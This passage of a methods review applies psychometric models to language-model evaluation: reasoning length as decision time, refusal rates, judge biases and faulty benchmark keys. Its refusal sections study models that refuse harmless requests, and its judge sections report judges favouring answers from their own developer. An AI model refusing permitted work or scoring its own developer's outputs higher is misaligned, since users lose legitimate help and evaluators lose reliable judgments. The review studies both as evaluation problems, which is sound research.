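Chen and colleagues propose a different measure of effort, the share of tokens for which the language model's internal prediction keeps changing until its late layers. This share had an average correlation of 0.68 with accuracy, which makes it a better sign of successful reasoning than length. That doesn't make it a better substitute for decision time, because harder questions in a diffusion model produce slower and less accurate answers. Decision time should therefore normally correlate negatively with accuracy across questions, as token count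 does.

### Time spent on errors

People and language models can find the same problems hard but differ in when they stop working on them. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule and draws the resulting grid.

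The language models' failed attempts were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, mostly because the models failed more often on harder puzzles. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, the failed ones were still 26% longer. Humans' successful attempts, by contrast, lasted 27% longer than their failed ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the 26% comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle and may not hold for repeated attempts by one model.

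Part of the human pattern seems to come from people giving up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Accounting for the number of changes roughly halved the link between success and time.

A second task, on everyday physical and social situations, gave similar results, although the difference was not significant for people. The third task, Cortes, was about relations between things. When Wang analysed people and language models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. When Wang analysed them together, the models' failures were again longer, but each model made only five to eight errors.

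These results weaken the analogy with people but do not rule out a diffusion model for language models. Slow errors are common in human decisions too. The simplest diffusion model cannot explain them, so in 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff let the drift rate vary from one trial to the next. Suppose the boundary separation is 2 and the drift rate is 1.10 on half the questions and zero on the rest. Accuracy is then 90% on the first half, with an average response time of 0.73 seconds, and 50% on the second half, with an average of 1 second. Most errors come from the slower half, so errors take 0.95 seconds on average and correct answers take 0.83. Long failed traces fit this pattern, but the model would need an additional process to explain people who give up early.

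The comparison also goes beyond the standard diffusion model, which describes a choice between two answers, because drawing a grid involves many decisions.

### Effort settings and token budgets

Some language models have a setting for reasoning effort. If reasoning length works like decision time, higher effort should widen the boundary separation without changing the drift rate, which would make the reasoning longer and the answers more accurate. Varying the setting would be a natural test of selective influence.

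Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on six reasoning tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation between reasoning length and human response time was almost identical across the three settings, averaging 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on a transformed scale. They suggest that training fixes how a language model divides its effort between problems and that the effort setting only limits the total.

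The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the effort setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning. On arithmetic, the average length was nearly the same at low and high effort. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. Even if the setting had changed the length, the correlation could have stayed the same, because doubling the length of every trace adds the same amount to every log length. To test boundary separation, an evaluator should examine accuracy and length, not the correlation with human data.

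The study's arithmetic results are more informative. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the language models wrote more for the harder version of a problem, such as one with three numbers instead of two. This makes it unlikely that reasoning length is only a matter of style.

Wang proposes a better manipulation: assign token budgets at random, ask the same questions repeatedly, and require an answer when the budget runs out. Because the evaluator decides when the reasoning stops, the language model's own caution matters less. If evidence accumulated steadily and the language model never stopped early, its accuracy after T tokens on a two-choice question would be

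z(accuracy) = v × √T

If a language model accumulates evidence steadily as it reasons, and its accuracy is 69% after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy should reach 84% after 4,000 tokens and 98% after 16,000. Accuracy that levelled off much earlier would count against steady accumulation.

### A model of evidence in known steps

Researchers can also study evidence accumulation without measuring time, by controlling each piece of evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) does this with a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player samples the buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then says which one usually shows red. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 games in every condition.

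The researchers know every result a player has seen, so they can calculate the correct probability that each button is the biased one. Their measurement model describes how the player's choices depart from these probabilities. For the final answer, each button k gets a score:

score of button k = κ × h_k + ln ω_k

The probability of choosing a button is proportional to exp(score). The *memory* h is the player's remembered evidence for the button, and κ (kappa) sets how strongly that evidence guides the choice. The *choice bias* ω is a preference for certain buttons regardless of the evidence, such as always favouring A.

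A parameter β controls the memory. When β is zero, all rounds count equally. A positive β gives more weight to recent rounds. For example, with β = 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago counts 37% as much as evidence from the latest round. A negative β gives more weight to the first rounds.

Suppose the evidence gives button B a probability of 55% and each of the other three buttons 15%, and the player has a choice bias of 40% for A and 20% for each other button. With perfect memory and κ = 1, the player chooses B 48% of the time and A 26% of the time. With κ = 3, these become 92% and 4%. The bias is the same in both cases, but it rarely affects the choices of a player who follows the evidence closely.

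During sampling, the measurement model has separate choice biases and includes *inertia*, a tendency to press the same button again. Blocking buttons helps separate inertia from following the evidence, because it forces the player to reveal a second choice.

The parameters performed well in most checks. The researchers could recover them from simulated data, and the fitted model predicted new choices better than each player's overall button frequencies. In simulations, lowering κ worsened only the final answers, while changing the memory worsened both sampling and answers. The memory parameter is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random, because their choices barely depend on the evidence.

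Guiomar and colleagues tested eight language models with both low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced the loss from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0 points. It generally moved β towards zero, raised κ and reduced inertia. It only partly reduced choice biases, which varied widely even among the best players. The effort setting had a large effect in this game, unlike in Hu and Wang's arithmetic tasks, but it changed several parameters at once.

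Token counts did not reliably indicate how much reasoning helped. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose a button to sample and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, but reasoning generally improved the final answers more.

The game still has no equivalent of boundary separation, because the rules fix how many samples a player gets. If players could stop whenever they wanted, the number of samples would measure decision time without depending on how wordy they are. Xue and colleagues allowed this in a second experiment, in which language models could answer before seeing all 20 letters. But they answered without written reasoning and gave too much weight to recent letters, so a standard diffusion model would not describe them well. Repeating the experiment with reasoning switched on would give more suitable data.

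## When the data can and cannot fix the parameters

Signal detection theory estimates two parameters, d′ and c, from two refusal rates. Both parameters are identifiable, but the theory fits any pair of rates perfectly, so these data cannot test it. Testing a measurement model requires more data points than parameters.

### Counting parameters and data

*Random Effects Multinomial Processing Tree Models* (Nestler and Erdfelder, 2023) describes a processing tree for a memory experiment in which people study related word pairs, such as "rose" and "tulip", along with single words. In the recall test, each pair falls into one of four categories (both words recalled together, both recalled apart, one recalled, neither recalled), and each single word into one of two. The proportions in each set must add up to 100%, so the pairs supply three free proportions and the single words supply one. The tree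 also has four parameters, so no free proportions are left over to test it. If the researchers assume that words from pairs not stored together are as easy to recall as single words, the tree has only three parameters and the data can contradict it.

Even enough data points may not fix the parameters. Suppose a respondent to a personality questionnaire has trait t and bias b, and also exaggerates, multiplying every centred answer by e. The averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items become e × (t + b) and e × (−t + b), so half their difference gives only the product e × t. A respondent with a trait of 1, a bias of 0.4 and no exaggeration (e = 1) has the same average answers as one with a trait of 0.5, a bias of 0.2 and e = 2. Adding more items of the same two types would not help. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that adding a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale to their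 equation would place further demands on the questionnaire.

The position-bias model of Fei and colleagues has the same problem on a larger scale. It fits roughly 308,000 parameters to 29 million free option probabilities, about 93 for each parameter, yet those data can't reveal a position preference that all the language models share.

Some parameters are identifiable in theory but hard to estimate in practice. A common extension of the two-parameter logistic model gives each question its own guessing rate. Fei and colleagues avoid this extension, partly because such rates are usually poorly identified. Strong respondents rarely guess, so most of the information about guessing comes from the weakest ones.

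### Two explanations for the same refusals

The conclusion can depend on the choice of measurement model. Suppose a new system prompt raises a language model's refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 98% and its refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 38%. Under signal detection theory, d′ rises from 1.68 to 2.36, so the new prompt improved the language model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

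The *two-high-threshold model*, a processing tree that psychologists use to study recognition memory, leads to a different conclusion. Applied to refusals, it assumes that the language model recognises whether a request is harmful with probability D and then always responds correctly. Otherwise it guesses, and refuses with probability g:

harmful requests refused: H = D + (1 − D) × g

harmless requests refused: FA = (1 − D) × g

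The thresholds are "high" because a harmless request never crosses the threshold for recognising harm, and a harmful one never crosses the threshold for recognising harmlessness. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives D = H − FA, and then g = FA/(1 − D).

| System prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c | D | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
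| New | 98% | 38% | 2.36 | −0.87 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Detection stays at 0.60, so the prompt changed only how the language model guesses. The two psychometric models can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the prompt had moved only the criterion until the language model refused 38% of harmless requests, signal detection theory predicts that it would have refused 92% of harmful ones. Under the two-high-threshold model, those rates would imply that detection fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

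This affects Gupta and Tanwisuth's evidence that clearer system prompts change the criterion but barely affect sensitivity. Under the two-high-threshold model, D for a typical language model in their study rises from 0.70 to 0.74 between the vague and the clearest prompts, and g rises from 0.15 to 0.23, so clearer prompts also appear to improve detection slightly. A shift in criterion alone would have raised D to 0.73.

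The two-high-threshold model also assumes that D is the same for harmful and harmless requests, and two rates are not enough to test this. If each kind of request has its own D, the old prompt's rates are consistent with any detection rate for harmful requests from 0 to 0.75.

The same equations can represent different processes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Parameter Estimates in Cognitive Models*, Singmann, Heck and colleagues describe a memory model in which D is the probability of consciously recollecting a word and g is the probability that an unrecollected word comes to mind automatically. Like the guessing rate in the opening example, g has no unique estimate when D is 1. When D is 0.95, only one case in 20 provides any information about g.

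A third system prompt could help decide between the explanations. Suppose it lowers refusals of harmless requests to 5%. The table shows how many harmful requests the language model would then refuse under each explanation.

| Measurement model | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Two-high-threshold, same D as before | 65% |
| Signal detection, equal spreads, d′ as under the old prompt | 52% |
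| Signal detection, unequal spreads that fit both earlier prompts | 16% |

In the last row, a single curve can fit the first two prompts only if its z-ROC slope is 2.26. That is well above the 0.52 to 0.84 that Cacioli found for factual questions, although refusals could behave differently. More prompts would make the test stronger, because the two-high-threshold model predicts a straight line on an ordinary ROC plot, while signal detection theory predicts a curve.

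The prompts must affect only the willingness to refuse. If each prompt can have its own d′ in signal detection theory, or its own D in the two-high-threshold model, either model fits any result. Changing the stated share of harmful requests is a better manipulation than adding advice on how to recognise them, because the advice could also change d′ or D.

### How often tests recognise two states

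The two theories also predict different patterns in graded evidence. If a language model either recognises a harmful request or doesn't, its log-odds of refusing might form two clusters, while signal detection theory predicts a single continuous spread. However, simulations show that tests for such clusters can often fail.

van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, examined a test from a study in which 20 people heard a vowel in noise while researchers recorded their brain activity. The test checks whether responses to the same sound vary along a continuum or switch between two states. It compares statistical models of these two possibilities in successive windows of 30 milliseconds. van Rooyen counted a decision for two states when that model ranked highest in at least three windows in a row.

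This rule detected two states in only 7 of 50 simulated data sets that had two. The dip test, a standard test for more than one peak, detected them in none, because the states were so close that their distributions merged into one peak. A method that analysed 16 windows together and allowed responses to vary in timing and strength detected them in 49.

The comparison can also make the opposite error and find two states in data that vary along a continuum. Van Rooyen applied the two statistical models from the brain study to 12,000 simulated data sets in the format of a language model experiment. Each data set varied along a continuum, but the comparison found two states in 989 of them. Most of these errors (651) came from the 1,000 data sets in which the items differed most in how much evidence they needed. At intermediate levels of evidence, some items had passed their threshold and others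 had not, so the responses looked like two groups.

Allowing for such differences between items removed the problem. The expanded procedure found two states in none of the 12,000 continuous data sets and in 599 of the 600 two-state ones. However, it may perform worse on real language models, because the two states were easy to detect in these data sets and the continuous data all came from statistical models that the procedure already included. The procedure's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow in half of the continuous settings.

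Harmful requests also differ in how obvious the harm is, so two clusters of log-odds across different requests would be weak evidence for the two-high-threshold model. An evaluator would need many versions of each request that differ in how much evidence of harm they contain. The simulated language model experiment had 168 texts for each of 64 concepts, with zero to eight clues per text.

### Shifted evidence or a shifted criterion

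Refusals alone can't show why a language model refuses too much. It may overestimate the harm in every request, or it may judge harm correctly but refuse at a lower level of harm. Suppose the evidence of harm averages 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the language model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold of 1.5.

| Language model | Average evidence, harmless | Average evidence, harmful | Threshold | Harmless refused | Harmful refused |
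| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 69% |
| Overestimates all harm by 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 31% | 93% |
| Refuses at a lower level of harm | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 93% |

The refusal rates depend only on the distance from the threshold to each average. Adding the same amount to both averages therefore has the same effect as subtracting it from the threshold, whatever the shape of the distributions. The criterion c combines these two changes and can't separate them, while d′ is unaffected by either.

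More requests of the same kind would not separate the two causes. Neither would using log-odds, since either cause could add the same constant to every value. An external scale of evidence like FLIPACT's also fails, because a language model that underestimates every benefit by one point has the same crossing point τ as one that requires an extra point of benefit before it acts. Asking which of two requests is more harmful doesn't help, because a shift that applies to both cancels out.

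Having the language model separately rate how harmful each request is could help show why a system prompt increases refusals. If the prompt makes the model overestimate harm, its harm ratings should rise too. If the prompt only makes it more willing to refuse, the ratings should stay the same. This test works only if the prompt doesn't change how the model uses the rating scale, which an evaluator could check by including requests with an agreed level of harm.

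The cause matters to a developer who wants to reduce unnecessary refusals. If a language model generally overestimates harm, examples of harmless requests that look dangerous could correct this, but a model that already judges harm correctly may only need an instruction to refuse less readily.

### Language models as a population

Item response models and factor analysis estimate traits by comparing respondents, so the results depend on which language models are tested. Tests for humans usually give a fairly small number of questions to many people. Fei and colleagues had the reverse, with about 167 questions for every language model. Meyer and colleagues consider even their 56 models a small sample for studying individual differences.

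Many of these respondents are also related. Meyer and colleagues counted the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 separately because they are distinct trained systems, but they may share training data and methods. Treating related models as independent makes estimates look too precise. For neuroticism, the correlation of +0.68 between forward and reverse averages has a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.80. If the 56 models were only as informative as 20 unrelated ones, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.86. Response bias would still account for more of the variance than the trait, but its share could be from 67% to 93%.

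Counting each developer only once would overcorrect, because Shao and colleagues found that models from the same developer can have different profiles. Profiles also varied with the language of the questionnaire, so even a single model may not behave like one consistent respondent.

A trait that describes differences between language models may not describe any one of them. Suppose newer models refuse more requests and are better at mathematics than older ones. A factor analysis could find a single trait behind both, although training one model to refuse more would not improve its mathematics. In one real example, models that reasoned at greater length tended to have greater ability, but within most individual models, longer responses were less accurate.

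van Rooyen argues that a released language model with fixed weights is one system and not a sample from a population. Training the same model several times could create a population, but that isn't possible for a model that is already released. An evaluator who studies one model must therefore vary the questions, and the conclusions then apply to that model's answers to new questions of the same kind. Repeating identical questions is no substitute, as the moral dilemma data showed.

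If an evaluator wants to generalise to new questions as well as new respondents, the analysis has to treat both as samples. Van Rooyen cites simulations of a method for comparing brain responses, in which participants and stimuli were both random samples but the tests treated only the participants that way. In up to 60% of the simulations, the tests found an effect that did not exist.

### How pooling changes the estimates

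Evaluators who test several respondents also have to decide how to combine the answers. *Complete pooling* estimates one set of parameters from all the answers. *No pooling* estimates separate parameters for each respondent. *Partial pooling* also estimates parameters for each respondent but assumes that they come from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the group average.

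Complete pooling can give a misleading answer when respondents differ. The table shows the two-high-threshold model applied to two invented language models that received the same number of requests.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | D | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First language model | 99% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second language model | 19% | 9% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of the separate estimates | 59% | 9% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
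| Complete pooling | 59% | 9% | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The pooled g is 0.18, although the average g is 0.50. The second language model does 90% of the guessing, so its guesses dominate the pooled estimate. If D and g had been unrelated across the respondents, complete pooling would have given the correct averages.

Singmann and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by fitting nine kinds of processing tree to 164 published data sets from 13,956 people. They used nine estimation methods that differed in pooling and statistical framework. On average, two methods' estimates of the same parameter differed by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But even after excluding one method that the researchers judged generally unsuitable for group estimates, 9.3% of the differences exceeded 0.10, and the largest was 0.97.

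The best single predictor of the size of these differences was which parameter was being estimated. The differences also tended to be larger when the estimates were imprecise or close to 0 or 1, or when respondents varied more. Correlations between parameters cause the error in the invented example but predicted little in the human data. Language models may be a harder case, because they can differ greatly from one another and their estimates can reach 0 or 1, as some did in the moral dilemmas.

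Singmann and colleagues recommend partial pooling as the default, partly because it agreed best with the other methods. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since partial pooling is a compromise between the other two approaches and should resemble both. A stronger argument for partial pooling is that it uses information from all respondents without treating them as identical.

Partial pooling usually assumes that the parameters have a single-peaked distribution across respondents, but language models from a few families could form separate clusters. It can also create a new identifiability problem. Nestler and Erdfelder show that a tree with both a group average and a general intercept for the same parameter cannot separate the two, so they set the intercept to zero. Three language models provide too little information to estimate a distribution, so estimating each model separately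 is safer. Singmann and colleagues advise researchers who need more certainty to compare several suitable methods.

### What separates the parameters in each case

The table compares the eight applications, with the main assumptions that remain in the last column.

| Application | Parameters | Data | What secures the separation | What remains assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement bias | Trait, response bias | Average answers to two types of item | Reverse-keyed items | The bias is equally strong on both types, and the language model understands the reversed items |
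| Position bias | Ability, sharpness, position preference, guessing | Option probabilities from many language models | Comparison between language models, or rotated options | Without rotation, the language models share no position preference |
| Refusals | d′, c | Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests | Harmless requests that look harmful | The evidence has equal spreads and has not shifted as a whole |
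| Human or AI authorship | Sensitivity, one criterion per condition | Log-odds for every text | Different stated base rates and option orders | A shift in all the evidence counts as a shift in criterion |
| Moral dilemmas | C, N, I | Four acceptance rates | Norms and consequences that vary independently | Norms for forbidden and required actions are equally strong, and the language model has no preference for "no" |
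| Declined questions | Willingness to answer, ability | Counts of declined, right and wrong answers | A second pass that requires an answer | Forced answers show what the language model would have said; without them, the answered questions may be a biased selection |
| Risky choices | Risk aversion β, consistency κ, position bias α | Choices between many pairs of portfolios | Both option orders, and returns and risks that vary separately | Position bias is equally strong in both orders, and one value equation fits all pairs |
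| Reasoning length | Ability, speed | Right and wrong answers and token counts from many language models | Token counts in place of response times | Length reflects the work of deciding and not a wordy style; a diffusion model would also need a fixed noise level |

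## How model estimates compare with raw scores

Fitting a measurement model takes more work than computing a proportion, and in some cases simple algebra shows that the model can't change the conclusion.

### When raw totals suffice

When every language model answers the same questions and all the questions have the same discrimination, an item response model estimates each language model's ability as the θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. The expected number rises with θ, so more correct answers mean a higher estimate, and ranking by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking by accuracy.

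Fei and colleagues' results fit this. Raw accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.866 with human preferences on Arena, and so did ability estimates from a model with equal discriminations. Letting discrimination vary lowered the correlation to 0.857, which is not a meaningful difference. Only their option-level model did clearly better than raw accuracy.

When discrimination varies, each correct answer counts in proportion to its question's a. The estimate is the θ that satisfies

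sum of a over the questions answered correctly = sum of a × P(θ) over all questions

Take 20 questions of equal difficulty (b = 0), ten with a = 2 and ten with a = 0.5.

| | Correct, a = 2 | Correct, a = 0.5 | Accuracy | Weighted total | Estimated θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First language model | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 18 | 0.57 |
| Second language model | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 60% | 13.5 | 0.09 |

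In the two-parameter model, a question's difficulty does not affect its weight, so hard questions earn extra credit only if they also discriminate better. If the formula allows for guessing, a correct answer to a question far above a language model's ability counts for less, because it was probably a guess.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that two language models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder questions, which were also more discriminating. Across more than 3,000 language models, however, ability and accuracy correlated at 0.99 on one benchmark and 0.96 on another. Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved between 23% and 31% of the models by more than 10 places, but 10 places is only about 0.3% of the ranking.

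Raw accuracy isn't comparable between language models that answer different questions. The adaptive test that Li and colleagues built gives stronger language models harder questions. On HellaSwag, which has 5,600 questions, it shortened the test without changing the conclusion. It used an average of 41 questions per language model and estimated accuracy on the full test with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for a random set of 100 questions.

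### Judging pairs of answers

Developers often evaluate open-ended answers by asking a language model, the judge, to pick the better of two. The raw score is a win rate. The *Bradley-Terry model* adjusts for the strength of the opponents by giving each competitor an ability θ and setting the log-odds that A beats B to θ_A − θ_B. *DIAL* (2026) notes that a version with an order effect, which accounts for which answer is presented first, dates from 1977.

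Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add terms for order, self-preference and length. In a simplified form, with A shown first:

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ × F + β × L

The order effect γ is positive if the judge favours the first answer. F is 1 if only A comes from the judge's own developer, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. L is the difference in length, in standard deviations.

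Suppose A and B are equally good, and neither F nor L favours either one. If γ = 0.405, A wins 60% of the time when it appears first, because ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. A competitor that always appears first will have a 60% win rate against an equal opponent, and more comparisons will make this estimate more precise but won't remove the bias. Showing each competitor first in half of the comparisons brings the average back to 50%.

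The table shows the estimates for MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. The last column converts each estimate into a win rate between otherwise equal answers.

| Advantage | Estimate | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown first | −0.165 | 46% |
| From the judge's own developer | 0.411 | 60% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 0.163 | 54% |

The printed 95% interval for the order effect, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but it is not centered on the estimate, so the upper limit is probably missing a minus sign. Kendall's τ between the corrected ranking and one from the plain Bradley-Terry model was 0.80, which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of language models in ten differently. The paper does not compare the corrected MT-Bench ranking with raw win rates.

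The self-preference estimate is less trustworthy. Katoch and colleagues describe the verdicts as GPT-4's, although they also report variation between judges. If GPT-4 was the only judge, a preference of 0.411 for OpenAI's models would look the same as those models being better by 0.411. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains when all judges and competitors come from the same two families. A judge from a third family would help separate the two explanations. Katoch and colleagues also say that models affiliated with the judge's provider received the largest upward corrections, but removing a preference for them should lower their estimates.

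The evidence on answer order is better. Katoch and colleagues found that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, which would help it if judges favour the second answer. Liu and colleagues analysed MT-Bench verdicts from 20 judges on six language models. Claude-v1 ranked first until they added a term for answer order. GPT-4 then ranked first, and the whole ranking matched the one from 1,689 human votes.

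Each comparison takes three model calls, two for the answers and one for the verdict, so needing fewer comparisons would save money and energy. Katoch and colleagues tested whether their statistical model needs fewer, but only in a simulation with 30 language models and six ways of pairing them. In almost all settings, it came close to the true ranking with fewer comparisons than win rates or average scores needed, especially when the pairings were unbalanced. The researchers do not report an overall percentage saved. Win rates and average scores also lack the Bradley-Terry adjustment for opponents, so the simulation does not show how much of the saving came from the bias terms.

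### Balancing the order or modelling it

Judging each pair in both orders takes four calls instead of three, since the judge can reuse the answers. It prevents either competitor from benefiting from its position, however large the order effect is. But averaging the two verdicts still makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer is instead better by 1 on the log-odds scale, it wins 96% of the time when it is first and 23% when it is second, an average of 60%. Without the order preference, it would win 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues show that for small differences in quality, averaging over the two orders multiplies the estimated sensitivity by 1 − D², where D is the share of choices for the first of two equal answers minus the share for the second. Here D is 0.8, so the estimated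 sensitivity is only 36% of what it would be without the order preference.

With a single judge, the better answer still ranks higher. The loss matters more when an evaluator gives insensitive judges less weight or drops them. On UltraFeedback, another collection of judged answers, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges in sensitivity when the analysis ignored order and 15th when it included order.

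An order term needs no extra calls if the order already varies, but it assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison. An evaluator can also collect verdicts in both orders and fit the order term to the separate verdicts instead of their average.

Swapping the order of answers does not correct for a judge's length bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied the ranking of individual answers, each with its own quality. In this setting, verdicts alone cannot show whether a judge favors long answers or the long answers are better. In 48 sets of answers, the data contained no information to distinguish these explanations, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The length effect became identifiable when the same content was judged in a short and an elaborated version.

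Katoch and colleagues rank language models rather than individual answers. Each model's answers vary in length, so the data can be used to estimate a length effect, but longer answers may still win because they are better.

Correcting for length without paired versions assumes that length is unrelated to quality. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues built answers for which this was true, the correction increased the share of the five best answers that five cheap judges identified, by 20 to 32 percentage points. On a set of summaries where human raters tended to prefer longer ones, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries identified, from 52% to 43%.

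### Faulty questions

Accuracy also depends on the answer key being right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions, using answers from 114 language models. They used a four-parameter logistic model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c is the chance that a very weak language model matches the answer key, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger language models are less likely to give the keyed answer, so the key may be wrong. In one question they flagged, the keyed answer was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

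The method flagged 874 questions. Excluding ambiguous questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong answer key. Counting how many of the ten strongest language models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. GPT-5.4 made the final decision about which keys were wrong, so both figures could include mistakes that strong language models share. A question with a tempting wrong answer can also look mislabelled.

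Some errors came from automatic labelling rules, and others had been copied from older benchmarks. One scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Each such agreement raises a model's accuracy score. The model may have seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to these tests, but Land and Bikel could not tell which.

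### Equal totals, different strengths

A language model can be strong on some questions and weak on others, which a single ability estimate hides as much as accuracy does. The latent-space model that Luo and colleagues applied to BIG-Bench Hard places language models and questions on the same two-dimensional map:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness − distance

For a given model ability and question easiness, a shorter distance between the model and the question means a higher chance of a correct answer. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

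*JE-IRT* (2025) argues that a single ability cannot describe language models, because weaker ones often correctly answer questions that stronger ones miss. However, some of these reversals would happen by chance even if there were only one ability. Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their measurement model already allowed each language model to do better or worse on each combination of task and correct answer, and adding the map still lowered the log-loss on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332.

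The map does not show which differences reflect real abilities. On a navigation task, the questions formed two clusters, one with the correct answer "Yes" and one with "No". Removing the effect of the correct answer changed the language models' ranks by a median of 61 places when the effect was assumed to be the same on every task, but by only 22 when it could vary between tasks. The large rank changes reported earlier therefore depend partly on how the researchers modeled the effect.

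### Three standards of comparison

Researchers most often test a measurement model by how well it predicts held-out answers. Adding order effects lowered log-loss by 14% to 23% on the four datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, which is strong evidence that the judges had position preferences. But a measurement model can predict well without separating bias from quality correctly, as in the length example, where completely different separations predict the same verdicts.

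*Stability when the format changes* is a more direct test, since a disposition should persist when the presentation changes, but there is less evidence on it. The adjustment by Luo and colleagues made rankings agree less with those from a format without option letters. Li and colleagues compared rankings from two random halves of a benchmark. On WinoGrande, the correlation between halves was 0.981 for ability rankings and 0.943 for accuracy rankings. But both halves used the same format, so a format artifact would be stable too. The steadier estimates that Xu and colleagues got from reasoning length have the same limitation.

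The third standard is *prediction of behaviour outside the test*. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 71 language models by estimated ability and by accuracy on medical exam questions, then compared both rankings with outside benchmarks, including human preferences and safety ratings. On the six benchmarks with a reasonably clear correlation, ability did better than accuracy on four and tied on two. The gains in Kendall's τ were only about 0.03 to 0.04. On the benchmark of open-ended questions, which covered 12 language models, the gain is equivalent to one pair of models changing places.

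Li and colleagues report larger gains in correlation between related tests. When they ranked models by estimated ability instead of accuracy, the correlation between rankings on two sets of school mathematics problems rose from 0.50 to 0.74.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) aimed mainly to predict language models' accuracy. They fitted an item response model with several abilities to answers from 65 language models on 163 tasks. After a new language model had answered 16 questions, they could predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. Choosing questions that use fewer tokens cut the total needed for this precision from 141,000 to 22,000 tokens. The method needs other language models' answers to the questions in a task, so it can't predict accuracy on an entirely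 new task.

A change to a model can make it fit much better but predict outside data only slightly better. On MT-Bench, adding the order term reduced log-loss by 16% for the judges' own verdicts but by only 1.5% for human votes.

Most of this evidence concerns ability, and the evidence for other dispositions is weaker. The self-descriptions that Contreras collected barely predicted behaviour, and propensity intervals only slightly improved predictions on unseen benchmarks.

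### Scores near the ceiling

If two language models answer every question correctly, no measurement model can rank them from those answers. When they make a few errors, converting their scores to log-odds spreads the scores out without adding information. On 1,000 questions, scores of 99.0% and 99.5% correspond to log-odds of 4.6 and 5.3. The standard error of the difference is about 0.55, so a gap of 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

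Faulty answer keys matter more when scores are close to the maximum. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a language model that always gives the right answer scores 98%, and one that scores 99% must have matched some of the wrong keys. Auditing the questions may then be more useful than improving the ability estimate. Language models with perfect scores can still differ in the probabilities they assign to the answer options and in the length of their reasoning, but the evaluator must show that these differences reflect ability.

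Bias correction also helps little when a judge already finds all the best answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, seven of the 15 judges found all five of the best answers without a length correction, and adding one changed nothing. For a simulated judge with no length bias, the correction lowered the share of best answers found from 86% to 79%.

The table compares the conclusions from raw scores with those from measurement models in the main cases. For MT-Bench, the middle column uses a Bradley-Terry model without an order term.

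| Case | Conclusion from the raw score | Conclusion from the measurement model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality questionnaires | Language models have distinct, reliable profiles | Response bias explains most of the differences, and the corrected profiles are fairly flat |
| Multiple-choice tests | Accuracy gives a good ranking (0.87 correlation with Arena) | Modelling the chosen options gives a somewhat better one (0.92) |
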